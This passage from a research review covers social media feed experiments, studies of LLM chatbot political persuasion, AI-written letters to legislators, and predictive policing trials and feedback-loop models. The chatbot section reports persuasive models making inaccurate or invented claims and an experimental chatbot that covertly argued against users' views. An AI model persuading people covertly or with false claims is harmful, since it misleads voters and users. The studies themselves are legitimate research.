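Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. The rankings had no more effect over six months than Piccardi's intervention had in one week, which suggests that the effect levels off instead of building up. The effect may also have been limited because the changes to the feed were milder and the extension did not work on phones, where most social media use happens.

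The evidence for even this small effect is moderate. Stray and colleagues examined ten outcomes, and if those outcomes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance by luck. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But all five rankings changed polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi's result was in that direction too. Support for partisan violence did not change, nor did news knowledge, even among those who got extra news. Participants had slightly worse experiences on the platforms but spent a little more time on X.

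Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outside developers write their own feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues used this in an experiment over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly gave 2,000 users an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or one that limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to think the people in their network were more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

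*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) could have missed a small change in behaviour. In a report published with the paper, a referee warned at the planning stage that feed experiments usually find effects on attitudes well below 0.1 s.d. and typically use samples at least ten times larger than the 1,600 people then planned. Bluesky's users also lean left.

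The largest of these experiments took place in India and examined hatred of minority groups. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied 8 million users of a video platform similar to TikTok and replaced its ranking with randomly chosen posts for some of them. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but mainly because the people most interested in them used the platform less. When those people did see toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before, so removing the ranking had not removed their existing interest.

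Feed experiments may give different results in different countries. The outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) mostly doubt that X's conservative tilt would automatically carry over to other countries. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argues there that ranking by engagement could favour a different side elsewhere, depending on what local media and users produce. If ranked feeds moved opinion to the right in one country and equally far to the left in another, a cross-country average would show no effect, although opinion had changed in both.

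The ranking on any one platform changes too. X has rebuilt its system since 2023, and in August Bonk (2026) reported on a newer study in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The 2023 results come from a particular version of the software under a particular owner, as do the Facebook results from autumn 2020, so having a ranked feed should not be treated as the same exposure in both.

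### What happens beyond the participants

All these experiments compare users with other users, but feeds may affect institutions through people in neither group. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that only about 21% of American adults use X, but journalists and politicians are very active there and carry its arguments into newspapers and parliamentary debates. If the ranking led newspapers to cover immigration more, participants on the chronological and ranked feeds would read the same newspapers, so the change would affect both groups and comparing them would not detect it.

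X's ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. Newspapers might lose readers and money as a result, which would affect a country's democracy score more than a small shift in individual users' opinions. Gauthier and colleagues measured users' views but not newspapers' finances.

Politicians have their own incentive to post attacks. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, who get far more engagement for attacking the other party than for describing what they have achieved in office. This does not contradict Piccardi's finding about hostile posts, which covered all sorts of people who post and counted only the participants' own reactions. The analysis also does not prove that politicians attack each other because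 of the ranking, since an audience might reward attacks on any feed.

Experiments with a few thousand people don't change these incentives. A member of Congress might get 5,000 reactions to an attack and 1,000 to a post about a new bridge. If researchers hid attacks from one user in 10,000, the attack would lose about half a reaction, and she would have no reason to notice. If the platform cut the reach of attacks by 85% for everyone, the attack would get about 750 reactions, fewer than the bridge post. She might then write more about bridges, and her rivals might do the same.

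Stray and colleagues expect platform-wide changes to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly for this reason and partly because calmer users share calmer posts. That is plausible for a ranking that demotes hostility. It is less clear for a chronological feed, where the easiest way to be seen is to post often, so politicians might attack one another more frequently.

A fall in affective polarization might also have little effect on institutions. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether affective polarization makes people more willing to accept undemocratic behaviour.

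Studies of mobile internet roll-outs capture changes across whole populations, but they cannot separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else people do online. A platform could come closer to isolating the effects of ranking at that scale by choosing entire regions at random and changing the feed for everyone in them, including politicians and journalists. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit, Bluesky and the Indian platform all assigned feeds to individual users.

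## Experiments on AI-written messages and chatbot persuasion

The feed experiments changed which posts people saw. Most experiments on generative models instead have people chat by text with an LLM instructed to change their minds. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults online in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues.

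Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued one side, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average, participants ended 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the model at the start, the gap was 15.2 points. We can't tell from these averages how many people changed sides, since a shift of about nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine or that a third of people moved by 28.

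In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The gap in the British experiments was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

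### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Many people worry that AI will tailor political messages to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. This is evidence against the theory that automated personalisation is what makes AI politically new, at least for generative models. However, a platform that has stored someone's messages for years has far more data than these models had.

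The model was more persuasive when instructed to present information and evidence (an effect of 10.6 points) than when simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points). Instructing it to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than either. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Training mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points. When a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the most promising one, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier GPT-4o. A campaign without much money might be able to copy this method, but the second model was a modified GPT-4o, so the method still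 depended on a large company.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. An LLM with web access rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions asked for information. The researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive feature would move people 15.9 points on average and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

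The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that David Rand, a senior author, suspects a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

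### Voters in three elections

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion about candidates in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American part, in which 2,306 citizens said before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. After three rounds of messages, they answered again.

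The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, while co-author Gabriela Czarnek gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly firmer in their support.

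The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. Opposition voters' preferences moved by about 10 points in both countries. One plausible reason the effect was larger than in the United States is that Americans had known Trump as a candidate for nine years, while Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberals for less than two months. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports shifts of 10 points or more on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, on which few people would have had settled views.

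The chatbot again persuaded people mainly by citing facts. When the researchers stopped it from doing so, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Two rival campaigns that used the same model could therefore mislead voters to different degrees, even if both told it to be truthful.

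### Newer models against advertisements and professionals

The newest models in these two studies were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from early 2025. At that time, chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos that political campaigns already use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and videos arguing for the same policies.

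Later models were more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments, run in August and November 2025 with 19,145 participants. In the first, talking with one of four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. A 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

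In these experiments, asking for facts made Claude slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. The earlier finding about information therefore depends on the model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders, a harder test than a short video. It tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against 294 people in text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The best persuaders could win £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI moved people about 14 points, the debaters 8.3, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary online workers 4.7. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI's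 average.

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and the gap narrowed only slightly. It disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about 50 words per message and take a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did. Under these limits the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage came from producing a lot of relevant text quickly, which fits the theory that each technology matters for the task it makes easier.

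### From opinions to actions

None of these experiments checked whether anyone voted differently. Signing a petition is closer to political behaviour than rating an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using 14,779 British adults. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with people who had talked to an AI about something neutral.

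The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Of eight strategies, giving information changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures. Changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

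This suggests that a chatbot might affect elections more by getting supporters to the polls than by converting opponents, and the 9.4-point average from the first British study provides little evidence on this. However, voting usually takes more effort on a particular day than the minute needed to sign a petition at the same computer. Participants also signed straight after the conversation, so the persuasion had no time to wear off.

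### Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a general-purpose chatbot to study what happens when people use one for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others had the ordinary version, and some of that group also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

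Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the quiet argument would have changed about 1 vote in 100, compared with 21 in 100 for the open conversation. The open-conversation group answered immediately after talking to the chatbot, and most of that effect would probably have faded.

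The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity was only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people the argument reached was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The passages about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

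Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

A determined company could go further than the researchers, who deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. On the other hand, they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of the conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

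### From an experiment to an election

The effect of a persuasive technology on an election depends on how many voters it reaches, how far it moves them, how much of the shift lasts until polling day and what the other side does. Experiments with paid participants are good at measuring how far a technology moves people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on this at the expense of studying how many people it reaches.

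Chen and colleagues had difficulty reaching voters in their 2025 study. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and some of the advertisements offered a dollar for doing so. In one comparison, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an invitation shown to 100,000 voters would produce about 880 conversations. Among the study's paid participants, the chatbot raised support for the policy it argued for by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was 5 points a month later. If real voters responded the same way, the campaign would win over about 115 people at first and have about 44 left after a month.

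| Experiment | Effect straight after the conversation | What remained | Time since the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o on British policy issues | Not a single figure for all conversations | 36% to 42% of the effect | 1 month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, US presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | About a third of the effect | About 1 month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, Claude on immigrants' college fees | About 13 points | About 5 points | 5 weeks |
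| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, several newer models on British policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |

Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary online video advertisements. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey carries over to the real world. The median estimate from the 12 experts they asked was 14%, and the researchers used the lowest, 1%. With the median, an advertisement that costs five cents per viewer would persuade a voter for about $7. They applied no discount to the chatbot conversations. In surveys, newer models persuade about one and a half times as well as an advertisement, which is far too small an advantage to make up this difference.

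Opposing campaigns can both use chatbots. If each American campaign had used one in 2024 to reach the same number of the other side's likely voters, the effects in Waldron's account imply that the average preference across both groups would have moved about 1.2 points towards Harris, instead of about 2 points if only her campaign had used one. The remaining advantage might come from the model, the candidates or chance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have the same AI, power may pass to the company that supplies it, because the company can decide which positions its model will argue for. Tirole has a similar worry about platforms, but an AI developer could favour one side in this way without any data on voters.

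Small effects could still decide a close race, and campaigns might reach people without inviting them to chat. They could use text messages, for example, since they already send billions of them. Some voters will also consult chatbots on their own, so getting their attention isn't a problem, but these voters are likely to be interested in politics already and therefore harder to persuade.

Most of these effects cannot be compared with those of ranked feeds. The conversational experiments measured opinions within minutes, on the exact question the model had just argued about. Gauthier and colleagues asked X users about a range of issues after seven weeks of ordinary scrolling, and no one had instructed the feed to change their answers. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, so their two-degree shift is a different kind of effect from the 9.4 points in the first British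 study, although both are on 100-point scales.

The eight-week chatbot experiment is the closest match to the study of X's feed, because both measured Americans' policy views after weeks of everyday use. The estimated effect was 0.034 s.d. for using the chatbot and 0.12 s.d. for switching on X's ranked feed, but the plausible ranges overlap (0 to 0.07 and 0.04 to 0.21), and one study covered a single issue while the other used an index of many. Although chatbots have had much larger effects in surveys, this comparison gives no reason to think that they change opinions more than feeds do in everyday use.

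### Letters to legislators

An LLM can affect an institution without changing any voter's mind. Legislators learn what their constituents want partly from letters, which are informative because the writers cared enough to write them. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether AI-written letters could pass as real ones. They sent 32,000 emails about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes to more than 7,000 US state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the other half.

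The researchers compared reply rates, reasoning that busy legislators would ignore clearly robotic messages and prefer to answer real constituents. In their account for Brookings, human and machine emails got virtually identical reply rates on gun control and health policy. On education, the machine emails got more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kreps and Kriner concluded that legislators found the AI-written text almost as credible as the students' letters. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so legislators would probably find it even harder to tell AI-written emails from human ones today.

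Suppose a legislator receives 200 letters about a plan to close a school, 120 in favour and 80 against. If a lobbying group used an LLM to write 100 of the letters in favour, only 20 constituents wrote in support. A legislator who trusts the letters will back a closure that most of the constituents who wrote to her oppose. If she knows that some are fake but can't tell which, she may disregard all the letters, including the 80 real objections. Checking that each name belongs to a resident would not show who wrote the text. Some AI-written letters are also honest, since a resident who finds writing difficult may use an LLM to express her own opinion.

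Legislators' offices answered such letters in the experiment, but this does not show that the letters influenced a vote. Replying takes a legislator little effort, and staff may send a standard reply. Legislators received fewer than five emails each on average, so the experiment could not test what happens when thousands arrive.

Officials running public consultations are supposed to consider the arguments and evidence in each submission, as well as how many people agree. If 500 submissions each contained 37 checkable claims, as the AI's conversations did in the contest with human persuaders, officials would have 18,500 claims to check. They could not safely rely on instinct to find the false ones, because in that experiment the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

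## Trials, audits and simulations of predictive policing

Most trials of predictive policing randomise which map officers carry or which districts get forecasts, and measure burglaries, shootings and arrests. No trial has randomised police forecasts and measured voting, trust or the independence of courts, so any claim about how predictive policing affects political institutions has to combine these trials with other research.

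### Los Angeles: software against crime analysts

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared forecasting software with the Los Angeles Police Department's crime analysts. The trial ran in three of the city's police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and an analyst separately marked 20 boxes per shift on a map, each 150 metres square, where they expected burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. A random draw then decided which map officers received for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend spare time in the boxes and police what they saw.

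The software borrowed its method from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. The expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's long-run rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds θω to the rate, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. If a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day and each burglary adds 0.01, the forecast just after a burglary is 0.03. With ω at 0.1 per day, the forecast falls to about 0.024 after ten days. The model uses the place, time and type of past crimes and no information about residents.

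The software predicted crime better than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, the researchers tested each method on days when officers carried the other map, so that patrols would not affect the result. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, compared with 1.0% for boxes placed at random. The software also did better in two divisions in Kent, England, but by a smaller margin.

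The evidence that better forecasts reduced crime is much weaker. Over 510 days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes chosen by the software was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, compared with no patrols in the boxes. Patrols in the boxes chosen by analysts were associated with a fall about half as large, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates are so imprecise that a gap this large would appear by chance in about four trials out of ten if both maps worked equally well.

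Patrol time was also not random, because officers went to the boxes when emergency calls left them free. A quiet day could therefore have produced both more patrolling and less crime. The map used each day was chosen at random, so comparing days with different maps avoids this problem, but that comparison shows little difference. In the Foothill division, which used each map for 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's. Five of the seven researchers were founders or advisers of PredPol, the company that sold the software.

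In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. This result matters more for politics than for crime, because forecasts that hardly move send police back to the same streets, where the same residents meet them repeatedly.

### Shreveport and Chicago

RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes a similar trial in Louisiana in 2012. The police estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month for every 400-by-400-foot square. Three districts received maps showing squares above 40% in orange and above 60% in red, and their officers worked overtime in the marked squares. Three matched control districts spent their overtime on clusters of recent property crime. Crime did not fall measurably more in the districts with forecasts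 than in the control districts.

Six districts are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the police did not run the programme as planned. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and officers' monthly hours on the programme fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, property crime fell by 35% in two of the forecast districts, relative to their controls, but the reduction did not last. Officers in those two districts looked for people breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously. They searched anyone with a warrant or a serious record and asked everyone else about burglaries. Stops like these may reduce crime with or without a forecast, and they bring police into contact with people who have done little wrong.

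Chicago's police made predictions about people instead of places. In March 2013 they listed 426 people at high risk of being murdered. The model counted how many of a person's past co-arrestees, and of those people's own co-arrestees, had later become homicide victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood followed the 426 for a year in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The police were unwilling to put people on the list at random, so the researchers compared the listed people with unlisted people who had similar risk scores and arrest histories.

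People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were about 50% more likely to have a "contact card", an officer's record of an encounter, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the last figure is based on only nine arrests. The list forecast who might be killed, but the police told the researchers that when a shooting took place, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects.

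The list could not have prevented many murders, because only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on it. Listed people were more than 200 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but their risk was still only 0.7% in a year. More than two thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at police management meetings never mentioned the list. The developers report that a later version did better, with 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest involved in gun violence within 18 months.

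### Later audits and current use

After the Los Angeles trial, PredPol sold its software to other American police forces and renamed itself Geolitica. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared the company's forecasts with reported crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey. According to Gizmodo, the audit covered 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018, and under half a percent were correct.

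The auditors' figure and the 4.7% from Los Angeles measure different things. The Los Angeles researchers counted the share of crimes that fell inside a box, and the auditors counted the share of boxes in which the predicted crime happened. In the Southwest test, 46 crimes fell in about 4,680 boxes, so by the auditors' measure the software was right at most 1% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for random boxes. Almost all forecasts for one block and one 12-hour shift will be wrong, but useful software will be wrong less often. For residents, this means that the expected crimes will not happen in about 99 of every 100 boxes that officers are told to watch.

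Good evidence remains scarce. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, collected 161 studies of place-based forecasting and rated the evidence in only six as strong. It gives less weight to studies that test software on past crime data, since these involve no actual patrols.

Several of the best-known programmes have ended. Chicago retired its list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, some cities have banned such software, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the criminologist David Weisburd observes that the original applications "have come and gone" while police continue to use newer data tools. Predictive policing is still common in Britain, where Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 police forces that had used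 place-based forecasts and 11 that had used person-based ones. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' fuller proceedings (2025) suggested that AI-driven forecasting could become an integral part of police software. If so, a force might use forecasts every day without having bought a product called predictive policing.

### How records can mislead a forecast

Police find crimes where they patrol, so their patrols partly determine the records that a forecast learns from. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse the consequences in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

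Suppose two districts, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of crime, but the police start with records of six crimes in Eastside and four in Westside. Each day they send their only patrol to one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the records. If the patrol comes across a crime, the police add it to the records. They learn nothing that day about the other district.

On the first day the patrol goes to Eastside with probability 0.6. If it finds a crime there, Eastside's share of the records rises to 7/11. If it goes to Westside and finds one there, Eastside's share falls to 6/11. The expected share after the first recorded crime is

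0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is exactly where it started. The same calculation works after every later crime. Across many imaginary cities that start this way, Eastside's long-run share of patrols therefore averages 0.6, although it has only half the crime. Ten years of patrolling would not correct the initial error, because the records reflect where the patrol went as well as where the crime was.

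Eastside's share of patrols would settle at a different value in each city, depending on chance events early on. These values follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.15. In roughly one city in four, Westside would end up with more patrols despite starting with fewer recorded crimes. Longer records make the initial error harder to change. If the police began with 600 recorded crimes in Eastside and 400 in Westside, the standard deviation would be only 0.015, and almost every city would settle between 0.57 and 0.63.

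The result is very different if one area has slightly more crime. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to Eastside and an 11% chance in Westside, Westside has 52% of the crime, but the model eventually sends it every patrol. On average, each visit to Westside adds slightly more to the records than a visit to Eastside, and the larger records bring more visits.

The runaway effect can be very slow, however. If Eastside again starts with six records and Westside with four, and we ignore luck, Westside needs about 6,500 patrols to draw level, or 18 years at one patrol a day. Over the life of a real programme, the error in the starting records could matter more than the runaway effect. The effect is faster if the model gradually drops old records. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, this way, the model converged on sending every patrol to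 the area with more drug use, which should have received 57% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a district that no patrol has visited. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows where patrols end up if the police give equal weight to reported crimes and crimes that patrols find. The calculation assumes that residents report the same share of crime in both districts.

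| Source of the records | Chance of finding a crime per visit | Eastside's long-run share of patrols | Eastside's share of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | Equal | 60% on average, but varies by city | 50% |
| Patrols only | Eastside 10%, Westside 11% | 0% | 48% |
| Patrols and residents | Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Patrols and residents | Eastside 10%, Westside 11% | 46% | 48% |

The risk of a feedback loop depends on the kind of crime. Victims usually report burglaries, but buyers and sellers don't report their own drug deals. A forecast of drug offences would therefore rely mostly on what patrols find and could keep sending them back to the same places, while a forecast of burglaries would rely mostly on calls to the police.

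Calls to the police also give a skewed record of crime. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* reports that training on victims' reports instead of arrests does not appear to make the tools less biased. If Eastside's residents call about everything and Westside's distrust the police too much to call, the two areas will again appear to have different amounts of crime even when the amounts are equal.

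Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction, in which the police keep each crime found by a patrol in their records with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If Eastside gets 60% of patrols and Westside 40%, the police would keep 40% of the crimes that patrols find in Eastside and 60% of those they find in Westside. Equal crime then adds equally to both districts' records, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the Oakland simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The correction works only if patrols find crime at its true rate in both districts. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one of them, discarding records will not remove that bias.

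### Arrests in Los Angeles and elsewhere

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for such effects in the arrest records of the Los Angeles trial. The shares of those arrested who were Black, Latino or white did not differ significantly between days when the software chose the patrol boxes and days when analysts did, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. The software used mostly crimes reported by the public, so the feedback loop should have been weak in any case.

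Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when police used the software's map, but so did crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both maps in two divisions and lower with the software in Foothill, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. The software therefore concentrated arrests on certain blocks, while total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

The trial compared the software only with analysts' maps, so it does not show that predictive policing is unbiased. If those maps already sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods too often, the trial would find no difference when the software did the same. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, and only 1.6% of them end in arrest. The researchers think it improbable that stops rose while arrests did not, but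 they could not check. Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders of PredPol.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) also examined PredPol's software and reached a less reassuring conclusion about its use in another large American jurisdiction. In November 2019 police there added burglaries to the crimes that the software forecast, which changed the boxes officers were told to patrol each day. PredPol kept calculating boxes the old way but did not show them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that police were told to patrol with similar ones that they would have been told to patrol without the change.

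Serious crime fell by about three incidents for every 1,000 boxes, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring blocks. But the racial gap in arrests widened. For serious violent crimes, this was because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, suggestive evidence points to a rise in arrests of Black people. The jurisdiction's officers have wide discretion in traffic stops, so these are where a forecast that sends officers to a street could do most to expose existing bias.

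The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Brantingham and colleagues tested whether software made arrests more racially unequal than an analyst's map did. Jabri tested whether arrests were more unequal in flagged boxes than in similar boxes that were not flagged. If sending extra police to a place widens racial gaps no matter who chooses the place, software could widen them without doing worse than analysts.

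### From police contact to voting and trust

Of the three steps from a technology to an institution, the trials provide evidence only on exposure, which here means who meets the police. Research on voting provides some evidence on whether such meetings change political behaviour. Ariel White (2019), in *Misdemeanor Disenfranchisement?*, used the random assignment of cases to courtrooms in a large county court system, where some judges jail more people than others. Among people facing a first misdemeanour charge, a short jail sentence lowered voting at the next election by several percentage points, with the fall occurring among Black defendants but not white defendants. Jonathan Ben-Menachem and Kevin Morris (2023), in *Ticketing and Turnout*, found that traffic stops in Hillsborough County, Florida, also reduced voting among both Black and non-Black residents.

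Other studies found little or no measurable effect. In *Does Incarceration Reduce Voting?*, Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and colleagues (2017) found that the apparent effect of prison on voting in Pennsylvania shrank sharply, and in some analyses vanished, once they compared more similar people. People who go to prison may already have been unlikely to vote. David Weisburd and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned intensive policing of minor disorder to streets in three Californian cities and found that residents' views of the police did not measurably worsen.

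None of these studies involved a forecast. A night in jail is much harsher than seeing a patrol car on the corner, and a traffic stop on a main road may have nothing to do with where software sends officers. If each of the three steps in the chain had an independent 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a one-in-eight chance.

The effects would probably also be small. Suppose forecasts move 2,000 stops a year into a district with 20,000 adults, and each stop makes a different person two percentage points less likely to vote. The district would lose about 40 votes, equal to 0.2% of its adult population. Other districts would have fewer stops and gain about as many votes, so turnout across the city would hardly change. The loss might still matter in a close race for sheriff or district attorney, because the people whom the police stop most would have less say over who polices and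 prosecutes them.

This would probably not change a country's democracy score. The suffrage component of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index measures who has the legal right to vote, and someone who doesn't vote after a traffic stop still has that right.

### Forecasts as political control in Xinjiang

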